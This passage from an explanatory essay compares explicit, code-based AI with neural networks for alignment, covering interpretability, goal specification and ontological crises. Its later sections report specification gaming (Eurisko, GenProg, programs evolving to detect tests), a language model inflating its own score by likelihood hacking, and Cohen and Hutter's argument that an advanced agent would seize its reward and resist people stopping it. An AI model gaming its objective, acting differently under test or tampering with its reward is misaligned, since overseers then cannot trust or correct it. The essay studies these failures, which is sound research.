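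How much this helps depends on what the language model does. In Schema, the system that plays unfamiliar games, the model writes the rules and determines how they are used, so its habits can affect every choice. Such habits can have far less effect in AlphaProof, where the Gemini model only translated the training problems. The network that suggests proof steps also began as a pretrained language model, but it outputs only Lean tactics, so any good habits it had learned from people could hardly matter.

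A developer might instead use a language model to judge the system's plans. Byrnes rejects a similar proposal, a network trained to recognise good and bad behaviour. Such judges work for today's chatbots because developers train against them gently and keep the model close to its pretrained behaviour. A strong planner would search much harder for high scores and could find plans that score well without being good. Training a chatbot too hard against a judge tends to produce harmless nonsense, such as one repeated word. Byrnes worries that a more capable learner would produce a competent plan for a strange goal.

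Byrnes also thinks language models are losing their advantage. As more of their abilities come from training on whether they succeed at a task, fewer come from imitation, and he expects any language model that reached AGI to have shifted a long way toward such training. Language models would then be harder to align than they were in 2025, so the difference in difficulty between aligning them and aligning other kinds of AI would be smaller.

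### Follow the dominant paradigm or diversify?

Alignment researchers have to choose what to study before anyone knows which position is right. In *AI alignment, philosophical pluralism*, Tan argued that the field drew on too narrow a set of philosophical ideas. In the discussion that followed, not long after GPT-3 appeared in 2020, Tan said the field's reliance on deep learning was also too narrow.

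Tan argued, partly from history, that deep learning's popularity was weak evidence that it would last, because AI researchers had also been enthusiastic about expert systems in the 1980s and a family of Bayesian methods around 2010. At AAAI 2019, a large AI conference, most of the audience at a debate voted against the proposition that the field should keep focusing mostly on machine learning. Most papers there were about machine learning, and someone suggested, to laughter, that people wrote them because those got published. Tan also noted that Russell, Gary Marcus and the cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum all wanted to revive symbolic or Bayesian methods, and that where data were scarce, most recent progress had come from combining such methods with neural networks.

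Rohin Shah, who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of research in the field, accepted that scientists follow fashions but did not think this was a reason for alignment researchers to work on alternatives to deep learning. If there are a hundred plausible alternatives, he argued, a researcher who picks one will almost certainly pick wrongly. He thought AI researchers should explore the alternatives while alignment researchers worked on the dominant paradigm and stood ready to switch. He also thought a field with a million alignment researchers should obviously diversify, while one with five almost certainly should not. He judged that the field was still too small to diversify and that researchers knew too little about the alternatives. The field has grown considerably since then, which by his reasoning strengthens the case for diversifying.

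Shah expected hybrids of neural networks and symbolic methods to be useful in many applications, but he did not see that they created any new alignment problem. If somebody identified one that current work failed to address, he would be excited to see research on it and might do some himself. That leaves those who want to diversify alignment research to show that such a problem exists, which they could do with a single convincing example.

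The plan to switch later works only if there is enough time. Five years, the gap between the transformer and ChatGPT, might be enough to adapt existing methods and invent some new ones, but the two years or less that Byrnes expects probably would not be. He therefore wants people to work on reward functions for brain-like systems now, while such systems are still unimpressive, and points out that researchers can already study brains. Waiting is more reasonable for someone who expects the new paradigm to be gradual or a hybrid.

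Greenblatt and John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, later discussed how much current work would remain useful after the change. Wentworth holds that nearly every field has a big central problem, and that progress made on smaller problems before it is solved is unlikely to carry over to the paradigm that solves it. Greenblatt replied that many fields advance mainly through small improvements that fit together. He cited SAT solving and computer chess, among others, but admitted that all his examples had at some point gone through a shift that made much of the earlier work useless. Chess supports both views, since Stockfish dropped its hand-written evaluation but kept its alpha–beta search.

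Wentworth considers it "extremely obvious" that AI safety will go through such a shift before superintelligence. Greenblatt agrees that one is likely at some point, but thinks AI may already have taken over the research by then. People could hand the work to AI systems whose judgement they had good reason to trust, and let them deal with the next paradigm. Wentworth thinks this plan is dangerous because the AI may produce what he calls slop, research that looks fine on a quick review but is wrong. To hand over the work safely, people would have to recognise research that holds up in a new paradigm and ensure that the AI's more powerful successors stay aligned, which he regards as the hardest parts of the original problem.

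Greenblatt guessed that careful use of current methods could bring the risk of handing over to superintelligence down to perhaps 25%, and was open to arguments for a much lower figure. Wentworth found it hard to imagine any of today's techniques working on a mind that might not use neural networks or human language. Greenblatt replied that developers could keep using deep learning even after something better became available, so that their safety methods still applied. Wentworth granted that someone could try this but thought it very unlikely, since it would mean turning down every opportunity to change paradigm.

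Researchers who don't want to bet on a particular successor to neural networks could still change how they choose projects. *Does your paradigm beget new, good, paradigms?*, a short forum post, suggests asking whether a line of work is likely to lead to better paradigms for safety research, as well as whether it is making progress now. A better tool for reading one model's activations may do little to produce better paradigms if the next system has no activations. Finding out which kinds of goal give a planner reason to disable its off switch would be useful whether the system is a neural network, a probabilistic model or a logical planner.

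## Could people understand a large system made of readable parts?

The hope that explicit systems would be easier to align depends on people being able to read them. DreamCoder's sorting program has five calls and AXIOM's games have a handful of objects, but a transformative system would be far larger. People could be able to read every part of it without understanding the whole.

### Three meanings of "interpretable"

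In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) distinguished three properties that people tend to confuse. A model is simulatable if a person can work through its whole calculation in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if someone can say what each input, number and step means. It is algorithmically transparent if people know how the learning method behaves, for example that it will always reach the same answer.

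A simple formula for New York apartment prices has all three properties. It adds $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, then subtracts $260,000, so an apartment with one bathroom and 750 square feet comes to $840,000. Anyone can do the sum, every number has a plain meaning, and the method that fits such formulas to data is thoroughly understood. Deep networks do badly on all three counts, and Lipton notes that people do too, since nobody can trace the calculation in a brain.

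A person could follow every decision they were shown from a large model and still not know what the model does overall. A decision tree, for example, reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. A tree 20 questions deep can have over a million endings, although any one decision takes only 20 questions. Lipton therefore argued that long rule lists and deep trees can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

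The meaning of one part can also depend on the others. In a simple model of flu risk, the number attached to vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model includes old age. Algorithmic transparency declines least as a system grows, but it is also the least informative kind of transparency. A proof that a synthesiser always returns the shortest program that fits its examples does not show what that program will do next.

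### Rudin's case for readable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues for models that people can read from the start. The usual alternative is to keep a black box, a model too complicated or too secret to follow, and build a simpler model to explain it. Rudin objects that the explanation must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the original everywhere, nobody would need the original.

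An explanation can also match a system's predictions without describing how the system works. COMPAS is a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model of its predictions, found that this model relied on race, and accused COMPAS of doing the same. Rudin answers that COMPAS may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal record. A model that uses race could therefore imitate COMPAS without working the same way.

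COMPAS requires more than 130 inputs. If clerks mistype 1% of them, about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). Rudin reports that a model with three rules, which uses only age and the number of past crimes, predicts new arrests as well as COMPAS does. A judge can see at once that those rules leave out how serious the current crime is, and can allow for that.

Reading a model can improve it too. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the competing algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1%. The larger gains came from reading the models, which exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from. Lipton describes a model that rated pneumonia patients as less likely to die if they had asthma. This was true, but only because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively. A hospital that used the model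 to decide who could wait would have denied them that treatment.

Most of Rudin's evidence comes from structured data, such as tables with columns for age and past crimes, where simple models often do as well as complicated ones. Rudin also cites the psychological finding that people can keep about five to nine things in mind at once. Three rules fit within that limit, but nobody has found a list of rules nearly that short for holding a conversation or running a company.

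### Seeing the formula and missing the mistake

A model can be small enough to work out by hand and still not help people notice when it is wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four randomised experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. Everyone saw the same predictions, but only some saw the formula behind them. Some people were given the two-input formula above, and others were given one with eight inputs.

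In the first experiment, with 1,250 participants, people who saw the two-input formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. But they did not follow its predictions any more closely than people who saw a black box with eight inputs, even though participants would, on average, have done better on ordinary apartments by accepting the model's prediction.

The last apartment was chosen to make the formula fail. It had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, so the formula valued it at 3 × $350,000 + $726,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000. That is far too much, because a third bathroom adds little to a home with one bedroom. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who could not. Calculated from the published statistics, the difference was about $37,000, or 0.19 standard deviations, which is small but unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.003). On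 another apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, the two groups' estimates differed from the formula's prediction by similar amounts.

A second experiment with lower prices gave similar results. In the third, participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and the gap disappeared. In the fourth, the gap returned except among people who saw a warning that the apartment was unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the formula gave people so much to look at that they overlooked the apartment itself.

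The participants were members of the public doing a short online task, so the result may not apply to engineers. The researchers could easily design the trap because they could see from the formula that it overvalued bathrooms. Readability helped the researchers look for a failure, as an auditor of an AI system would, but it slightly hindered the participants, who were trying to get a job done, like staff who use the system every day.

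### XCON and its 6,200 rules

XCON, one of the first commercially successful expert systems, shows what happens to readable rules at a larger scale. The computer manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) began using it in 1980 to check customers' orders and work out how the parts of each computer should fit together. Each rule had a condition and an action, such as assigning an available power supply to a part that needed one.

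In 1987 Soloway, Bachant and Jensen reported that XCON had grown to 6,200 rules and that about half of them changed every year, or roughly a dozen every working day. Many of these changes reflected new DEC products rather than flaws in the program. But someone who understood all of XCON in January would have been out of date on about half of it by December.

XCON did its job well, but it was getting harder to change. Each rule made sense by itself, but the order in which the rules ran depended on which other rules' conditions were also true at that moment. With 6,200 rules there are over 19 million pairs. Most pairs never affected each other, but a maintainer had to know which ones did. The rules also specified what to do without explaining why. To make the program easier to change, DEC rewrote it in a language called RIME, short for "R1's Implicit Made Explicit" (R1 was XCON's original name),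 which made developers spell out the steps of the task and what each rule was for.

### A proof that nobody can read

At a still larger scale, a computer can check every step of an argument that no person could follow. The 200-terabyte proof mentioned earlier settles whether someone could split all the positive whole numbers into two groups without putting a complete Pythagorean triple in either. A Pythagorean triple is three whole numbers, such as 3, 4 and 5, for which a² + b² = c².

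A Pythagorean triple is three whole numbers with a² + b² = c². Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, showed that the numbers from 1 to 7,824 can be split into two groups so that neither contains a whole triple, but the numbers from 1 to 7,825 cannot. They gave each number a true-or-false variable for its group, and each triple two conditions that prevent its three numbers from all being in the same group. The program that writes out these conditions has 19 lines. A SAT solver then split the problem for 7,825 into a million cases and showed that none has a solution, which took 800 processors about two days.

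The last step of the proof is easy to follow. In every successful split of the numbers up to 7,824, 5,180 and 5,865 are in one group, and 625 and 7,800 are in the other. Since 5,180² + 5,865² and 625² + 7,800² both equal 7,825², the number 7,825 would complete a triple in whichever group it joined. But the only known proof that those four numbers must be placed this way is an enormous list of cases. A person reading 1,500 characters a minute would need about 250,000 years to read it. Heule and colleagues call such proofs "a giant heap of random information" from a human point of view, and ask whether a proof that people can read exists.

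Nobody has to take the result on trust. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes how a checker that had itself been proved correct by computer confirmed all million cases in 2,608 days of processor time. People then need to examine only the 19-line program and the statement of the puzzle. This works because the statement is short and exact, unlike the claim that a system does what its users intend.

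### Old flaws in public code

Serious mistakes survive for decades in ordinary open-source software, even though programmers write it for other people to read and anyone can inspect it. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw that would have let an attacker remotely crash a machine running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The model also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used program for handling video, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

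Experts had good reason to look for these flaws and could read every line of the code. The flaws were also accidental, whereas a search that tries millions of programs and keeps the highest scorer could select one whose faults are harder to spot, because obvious faults would tend to lower its score. However, an AI system found the flaws by studying the code, and people could then confirm and repair them.

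### When a name misleads

Readers of a program rely heavily on the names of its parts. In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), the AI researcher Drew McDermott warned colleagues against fooling themselves with such names. Naming a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" does not show that it understands anything. McDermott suggested calling the loop something like "G0034" and seeing whether anyone could still be convinced that it understands.

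Suppose a hospital's planning system contains a variable called "harm", and the code adds one to it whenever staff file an incident report. Every line is readable, but a plan that discouraged staff from filing reports would lower "harm" without making any patient safer. If the variable were called G0034 instead, a reader would see only a count of reports.

Programs written by computers make this problem worse. DreamCoder's learned operations have no meaningful names, so people have to work out what each one does. Language models supply names, but they pick ones that look plausible, such as "insulin memory" in Murphy's model of a diabetic patient. They have even labelled code that exploits a flaw in its objective as "regularisation", a legitimate statistical technique. The remedy is to test names against real events, for example by checking whether a variable called "harm" rises when patients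 are injured and nobody files a report.

### Understanding code without reading all of it

Software engineers rarely need to understand a whole program to answer a question about it. To investigate the variable "harm" in the hospital's system, they could search for every line that uses it and have a tool trace which later calculations it can affect. They could also run that code alone on invented patients, or fix the variable at zero and see which plans change. These methods work on code the engineer has never seen, but they are less exact if a program rewrites itself or chooses which code to run while it is running.

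The Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, has around 40 million lines of code, and no one person understands them all. Thousands of developers can still maintain it because they have divided it into parts that connect in agreed ways, so someone who works on disk storage can mostly ignore the code for wireless networks.

People designed those divisions, and a program that a computer finds by searching may have none. A search that favours short programs will use one operation for two unrelated jobs if that saves a few bits. Short code can also be slow to understand. If each operation in a library calls three from the layer below, a single call at the top of ten layers sets off 3¹⁰ = 59,049 basic operations. The top layer is easy to read only if the reader has a reliable description of the layer beneath it. Designers could reward clean divisions as well as brevity, but they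 would have to accept longer programs and find a way to measure how clean a division is.

AI systems can supply many of the descriptions. Language models now explain unfamiliar code far faster than a person can read it. Rudin's objection applies to these explanations too, because an explanation is not the program and may be wrong. But an engineer can test an explanation by using it to predict what a piece of code will do and then running the code. For some properties, a computer can check a formal proof that the code has them.

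### Neural networks look more readable than before

How much all this helps alignment depends on how readable neural networks are by comparison, and opinion on that shifted in late 2026. A neuron computes one of a network's intermediate values, or activations. Researchers had long thought most neurons were too muddled to study directly, because a single neuron might respond to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same neurons.

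*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata from the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that the view of most neurons as uninterpretable was largely mistaken. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the open language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. A 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even on a generous measure. The essay explains many apparent oddities by how neurons changed during training. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

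Other evidence supports this. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what activates it. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Facts are spread across more neurons, so making a model get one wrong usually requires changing many of them, though the neurons involved generally represent related concepts.

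In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model. A second model used the descriptions to predict whether a neuron would fire on a passage, and was right 95% of the time. However, the comparison passages were random text, which made the task easier than it would have been with passages on similar subjects.

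Readable parts already have some practical benefit. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in models. It also reports that most of the tested methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge seemed to hide it instead. Neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained for the purpose.

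Convincing descriptions can be uninformative, though. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) points out that several popular methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Its title refers to a brain scan in which a standard analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. This is McDermott's problem again, here with the researcher adding the label after the fact. The remedy is again to test what the label predicts.

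Size is a problem for neural networks, as it was for XCON. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons a model has to keep for each token (a word or part of a word) to predict almost as well as before. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The largest model needs about 46 times as many neurons for one token as XCON had rules.

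The connections between parts are another obstacle. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) explain in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that a network can contain strong connections between parts that never act together on real text. Someone who read the weights like code would mistake these connections for part of the mechanism, though they are useless or even slightly harmful.

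### Where the advantage of code runs out

The table compares the two kinds of system on questions that an engineer might ask.

| Question | Explicit code | Neural network in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What does this part represent? | The definition is exact, but the name may mislead | A short description fits most neurons, roughly |
| What can it affect? | Tools can usually list every use | Nearly everything after it, through connections that may have no function |
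| How can someone change one fact? | Often by editing one line or rule | Usually by changing many neurons |
| What will the whole system do in a new situation? | Run it and see | Run it and see |

Code has an overwhelming advantage in models with a handful of rules, because one person can check everything. XCON suggests that much of this advantage is lost by a few thousand rules, at least if nobody has organised them well. Good organisation and tools have kept software workable at tens of millions of lines, but at that size they only let people get exact answers to narrow questions. Nobody has tested whether people could get even those answers from a program of similar size that a computer had found by searching.

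One narrow question about the factory planner that gained by disabling its off switch is whether any part of its planning takes the switch into account. If the switch has its own variable, an engineer can answer that in minutes, which nobody can yet do reliably with a large neural network. But a planner that learned its own model of the factory might have no such variable. It might have learned only that production sometimes stops after certain people enter the control room, and that locking the door prevents this. The engineer would then have to recognise the off switch in a pattern spread across thousands of learned rules, much as they would in a neural network.

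## How would the system be told what to aim for?

A goal has to refer to something the system represents. If nothing in a planner's learned model clearly corresponds to an off switch, developers can't easily tell the planner to leave the switch alone.

Suppose a developer wants a system to keep an elderly tenant's flat comfortably warm. The developer could state the goal in ordinary words, perhaps with a few examples of comfortable rooms, and let a model trained on human text fill in the rest. That text covers enough about heating and old age for the model to infer that the instruction doesn't mean locking the tenant inside to stop cold air from entering. Alternatively, the developer could write a formula over the variables of an explicit world model, such as one point for every minute in which the variable "room temperature" is between 20 and 23 degrees.

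The formula is exact, so two engineers will always agree on how many points a day earned, and a planner can calculate which plan earns the most. Nobody can score "comfortably warm" this exactly, because the model's representation of the phrase is spread through its weights and may fail in unfamiliar cases. But the formula covers only what its developer thought of. It gives full marks to a flat at 21 degrees even if the tenant is locked in. If the temperature variable comes straight from a thermometer, it also gives full marks to a freezing flat with a lamp beside the thermometer. The developer can add a term to exclude each of these plans, but only after thinking of the plan. A weak planner would probably never find the lamp plan, so gaps in the formula matter more as planners improve.

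### When the system's concepts change

Even a formula without gaps can lose its meaning when the system improves its model of the world. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an ontological crisis, after the agent's ontology, which is the set of things and states its model contains. In one of the paper's examples, an agent that knows only classical physics aims to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which its formula defines by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, and its new model may not contain atoms at all. The formula would then have nothing to refer to, even though the region is as warm as before.

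Something similar happened on a small scale when AXIOM classified recoloured objects as new types. Its goal still applied because it was to score points. But a rule such as "keep away from objects of type 4" would have stopped applying without warning.

De Blanc proposes translating the goal from the old model to the new one. If U gives the value of each state in the old model, and φ maps each state of the new model to states of the old one, then the value of a new state s is U(φ(s)). To find φ, a computer searches for a pair of maps, one in each direction, that let either model reproduce the other's predictions as closely as possible, including predictions of what the agent will see. For example, it translates a new state into the old model, predicts there what an action would do, translates the result back, and compares it with the new model's own prediction. It then adjusts both maps to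 reduce the differences.

De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end, but then learns that there are five positions. The best map the computer found matched the ends with the ends, the second position with the old second, and the fourth with the old third. It split the middle position about equally between the old second and third. The right-hand end therefore kept its value of 1 and every other position had a value of 0, which is the desired result.

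The ends were easy to match because the agent can see when it has reached one. If the goal had instead been the third of the four positions, because it had a charging socket, the same map would give the fourth position in the new model a value of 1 and the middle one about 0.5. Those values may be wrong, because the calculation ignores where the socket is in the real corridor. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states, and it takes too much computation for large ones.

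People also have to reinterpret their values when their picture of the world changes, and de Blanc suggests studying how they do it. For example, physicists who learn quantum mechanics still heat their homes. A goal stated in ordinary words may benefit from this ability, because a language model has learned from people who kept using the word "warm" through several revolutions in physics. That would help less with concepts that a system invents and people have no words for.

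AIXI, an idealised agent that weighs every computable world, avoids the crisis. Its goal is to maximise a reward signal that it receives as input, and the definition of that signal doesn't depend on what the agent believes about the world. De Blanc found this unsatisfactory because the signal is only a proxy for what the designers want, and the agent may try to manipulate it.

### Eurisko and the heuristic that took the credit

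Specification gaming means scoring well on the stated objective in a way its designers did not intend. Doug Lenat encountered it with Eurisko, a program with no neural network. Eurisko stored its knowledge as labelled entries that a person could read. Some entries were heuristics, or rules of thumb for finding new ideas, which Eurisko could apply to one another to produce new heuristics. Each entry had a field for its worth, a number up to about 1,000, and a field for the name of whatever had created it.

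Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, describes a run in which the worth of a new heuristic kept rising although it did nothing useful. The heuristic looked for the most valuable new concepts and entered its own name as their creator. Lenat could read the rule but understood why it was doing so well only after watching it run. Preventing a repeat was harder, because the heuristics could alter any part of Eurisko, including any safeguard. Lenat eventually added a small part of the program that the heuristics could not change.

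Eurisko's best-known success also relied on loopholes. In 1981 it designed the fleet that won the American championship of Traveller, a space war game in which each player has a budget of a trillion credits. After about 10,000 simulated battles, it settled on 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, while most opponents had about 20 agile ones. Under one rule, a hit on a ship's crew cut their number to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko designed some ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100, which was still enough to run the ship.

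Lenat wanted to win the tournament, so these designs were a success for him. Someone using the same game to learn how to build good warships would have called them cheating, even though the rules and scores were the same. The program could not distinguish the two cases, because they differed only in what the person wanted.

### Evolved programs that passed the wrong test

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 stories from researchers who evolve programs and designs by computer. Some involve neural networks, but several of the clearest involve ordinary code. GenProg, for example, repairs faulty programs by making random changes and keeping the versions that pass the most tests. Researchers gave it a sorting program that sometimes failed, and it produced one that always returned an empty list. The tests checked only that the numbers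 in the output were in order, and an empty list has no numbers out of order.

In another experiment, the tests compared each program's output with correct answers stored in files. One program deleted the files, and the tests then gave it and all its competitors perfect scores. When researchers limited the processor time a program could use, GenProg produced programs that slept forever and used none.

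The biologist and computer scientist Charles Ofria studied small programs that copy themselves and compete for computer time. In one experiment, Ofria tried to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster by testing each mutant in isolation and deleting any that copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise. The programs had evolved not to copy themselves when they received the test's inputs. Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment. Certain tasks sped up copying, and the programs evolved to do those tasks only some of the time. A program that did them half the time had an even chance of passing the test. Ofria's programs had nothing resembling a plan, but they evolved the behaviour that developers worry about in language models, which is recognising tests and acting differently in them.

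Lehman and colleagues picked these stories from 90 submissions as the most striking, so the stories don't show how often such things happen. They think digital evolution probably surprises people most often by exploiting a score that rewards something other than what the researcher had in mind. The researchers usually solved the problem by correcting the score and starting again, but this didn't always work. A group of physicists wanted low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and the search put all the atoms at a single point. After they corrected their model, the search found a way to break another law of physics, and they gave up. Correcting a score by trial and error also works only if somebody notices each failure before it does serious harm.

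### Why an ideal agent might seize its reward

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that an advanced agent would have reason to interfere even with a score that people award sensibly. Hutter also invented AIXI. The argument concerns an agent that has to learn from its rewards what it should aim for. When people send it a large reward because something in the world pleases them, the agent can suppose either that the state of the world is what counts or that the sending of the reward is. Both explanations fit every reward it has received.

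Imagine a cleaning robot whose reward is a number that people show on a screen and a camera reads. The robot has 1,000 steps left and earns an average of 0.8 per step by cleaning. It could spend one step holding a card with the number 1 in front of the camera. Say it gives a probability of 99% to the idea that cleanliness is what counts, in which case the card earns nothing and the robot goes back to cleaning. It gives the other 1% to the idea that only the number reaching the camera counts, in which case the card earns 1 on every step. Its expected total if it tries the card is

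0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × (0 + 999 × 0.8) ≈ 801.2

The robot expects 800 if it only cleans, so it tries the card. The camera reads 1, so the robot learns that the card works and then has a reason to stop anyone from taking it away.

The general argument rests on six assumptions:

1. The agent is at least as good as people at forming hypotheses about its surroundings.
2. It understands what it could gain by testing them and acts accordingly.
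3. It has no strong built-in bias towards the explanation its designers intended.
4. The test costs little.
5. An agent with enough possible actions can probably find some way to take control of its reward.
6. An advanced agent will probably defeat people who try to stop it, if winning is possible.

In the robot example, the outcome depends heavily on the bias. If the robot assigned the camera explanation a probability below about 0.4%, the card would not be worth a step. The last assumption is easier to accept for agents far more capable than people. Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* compares such a contest to playing Go against AlphaGo. Writing for The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter concluded that humanity would probably not survive the use of a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind.

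In Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen discusses the objection that trained systems may not aim for reward at all. Training strengthens whatever behaviour came before the reward, so a network rewarded for cleaning may end up with a habit of cleaning, or a liking for clean rooms, and never consider where the reward comes from. This is a serious objection for neural networks, but it doesn't apply to AIXI, which is defined to maximise reward, or to an explicit planner that predicts its own score and picks the plan with the highest prediction. On this point, a design with an explicitly stated goal could be riskier than a trained network.

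Explicit designs also make some remedies easier. In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter describe an agent that judges every possible future by its current reward function. If it considers rewriting that function to give itself the highest score for doing nothing, it predicts that the room will stay dirty. The current function scores a dirty room badly, so the agent has no reason to make the change. It could still raise its score by putting the card in front of the camera if the function takes the camera's reading as its input. To prevent that, the designers could apply the function to the agent's own estimate of how clean the room is. But then the goal refers to a variable in the agent's world model, and the goal may lose its meaning if the model changes, as de Blanc described.

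Cohen and colleagues discuss other possible solutions and have concerns about all of them. A developer could make the agent short-sighted, make it avoid risk, train it to imitate people, or have it choose at random among fairly good actions instead of always taking the best. The agent could also infer what people want from how they behave.

### A language model that inflated its own score

Probabilistic programs are usually scored by marginal likelihood, the probability a program assigned to the data in advance. This score looks much harder to cheat, but the program itself reports it. In a recent experiment, Karwowski and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to write programs in the statistical language PyMC, using three tosses of a coin of unknown bias as the data. They rewarded the model with the logarithm of the number each program reported.

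Three tosses can come out in eight ways, so the researchers could run a program on all eight and add up the probabilities. For an honest program, the total must be 1. The program that treats every bias as equally likely passes this test. It gives three heads a probability of 1/4, three tails 1/4, and each of the six mixed results 1/12:

1/4 + 1/4 + 6 × 1/12 = 1

Now suppose the program contains an extra line that adds 10 to the logarithm. This multiplies every probability by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so the probabilities add up to about 22,000 instead of 1. The extra line doesn't make the program any better at predicting coins, but it raises the reward for three heads from −1.4 to 8.6. A program whose probabilities add up to 1 could never earn a reward above zero, because none of them could be greater than 1. Karwowski and colleagues call this trick likelihood hacking. They allowed a small margin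 in the test because the computer only estimates each probability.

They trained the model twice. In both runs, one of eight programs failed the test at the first check, after five training steps.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps completed | 29 | 28 |
| Programs that ran properly | 17,522 | 17,042 |
| Programs that used "Potential", which adds any chosen number to the score | 804 (4.6%) | 606 (3.6%) |
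| Programs with a reward above zero | 64 | 42 |
| Highest failure rate in any one check | 12.5% | 20.0% |

The failure rates are rough because each check covered only five to ten programs, so 12.5% means that one program in eight failed. The other rows cover every program that ran. Untrained language models produced exploits of any kind in fewer than 1% of their programs, so training encouraged cheating, although cheating was still not the norm when the runs ended. Using Potential is not always cheating, since statisticians have legitimate uses for it and the model's instructions listed it as an available feature. However, all the programs with rewards above 3 had added something to their scores.

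The language model was a neural network, but the loophole was in PyMC, which lets a program add any amount to its own score. A symbolic synthesiser that searched PyMC programs for the highest score could exploit the same loophole. It might even find it sooner, because a line that adds 10 to the score is shorter than a better model of the coin.

Karwowski and colleagues also closed the loophole with a restricted language in which no program can cheat in this way. It has three rules:

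1. A program must use each data point exactly once, by stating how probable it was, before it can use the value for anything else.
2. A program cannot add arbitrary numbers to its score.
3. A program cannot add two probability distributions together without weights, since the result would total 2.

They proved that every program in this language gives probabilities that total exactly 1. In the proof, each data point contributes a proper distribution that may depend on earlier points, and multiplying these together gives a proper distribution over all the data. A program's average score on new data therefore equals a constant minus a measure of how far its probabilities are from the true ones, so the only way to raise the average is to describe the data better.

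The restriction makes some honest models impossible to write. The researchers collected 1,163 existing models, mostly written in the statistical language Stan, and had a language model try to rewrite each one for SafeStan, a version of Stan with similar rules. It could rewrite 721 of them (62%) with minor changes or none. The researchers estimate that two fairly simple additions would raise this to 79.5%. The guarantee also does not cover numerical errors or flaws in the method that estimates the probabilities.

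This is good evidence for explicit languages, since nobody can prove anything comparable about a reward that comes from human ratings. But Karwowski and colleagues could define an honest score exactly, as one where the probabilities total 1, and nobody has an equation like that for a comfortable flat.

### Working out goals from behaviour

Developers could avoid writing the goal themselves if the system could infer it from what people do. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each goal after some actions:

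P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

Suppose a household robot assigns equal probability to a person in the kitchen wanting tea or soup. The person fills the kettle, an action to which the robot assigns a probability of 80% if the person is making tea and 30% if they are making soup. Multiplying each figure by the initial 50% gives 0.40 for tea and 0.15 for soup, so the probability of tea rises to 0.40/0.55, or 73%. The person then picks up a tin opener, to which the robot assigns a probability of 5% for tea and 50% for soup. Multiplying the previous results by these figures gives 0.020 for tea and 0.075 for soup, so soup is now more likely, at 79%.

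Finding P(actions | goal) is hard because it requires a model of how people pursue their goals. Many earlier systems assumed that people act almost perfectly, apart from occasional random mistakes. Tan Zhi-Xuan, who criticised alignment research for relying too much on deep learning, has worked on a more realistic model. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) treats a person as a planner who thinks only a few steps ahead, acts, and then thinks again. Its system, SIPS, is a probabilistic program that keeps a set of guesses about the person's goal and current plan, extends the plans as new actions come in, and drops guesses that no longer fit the person's actions.

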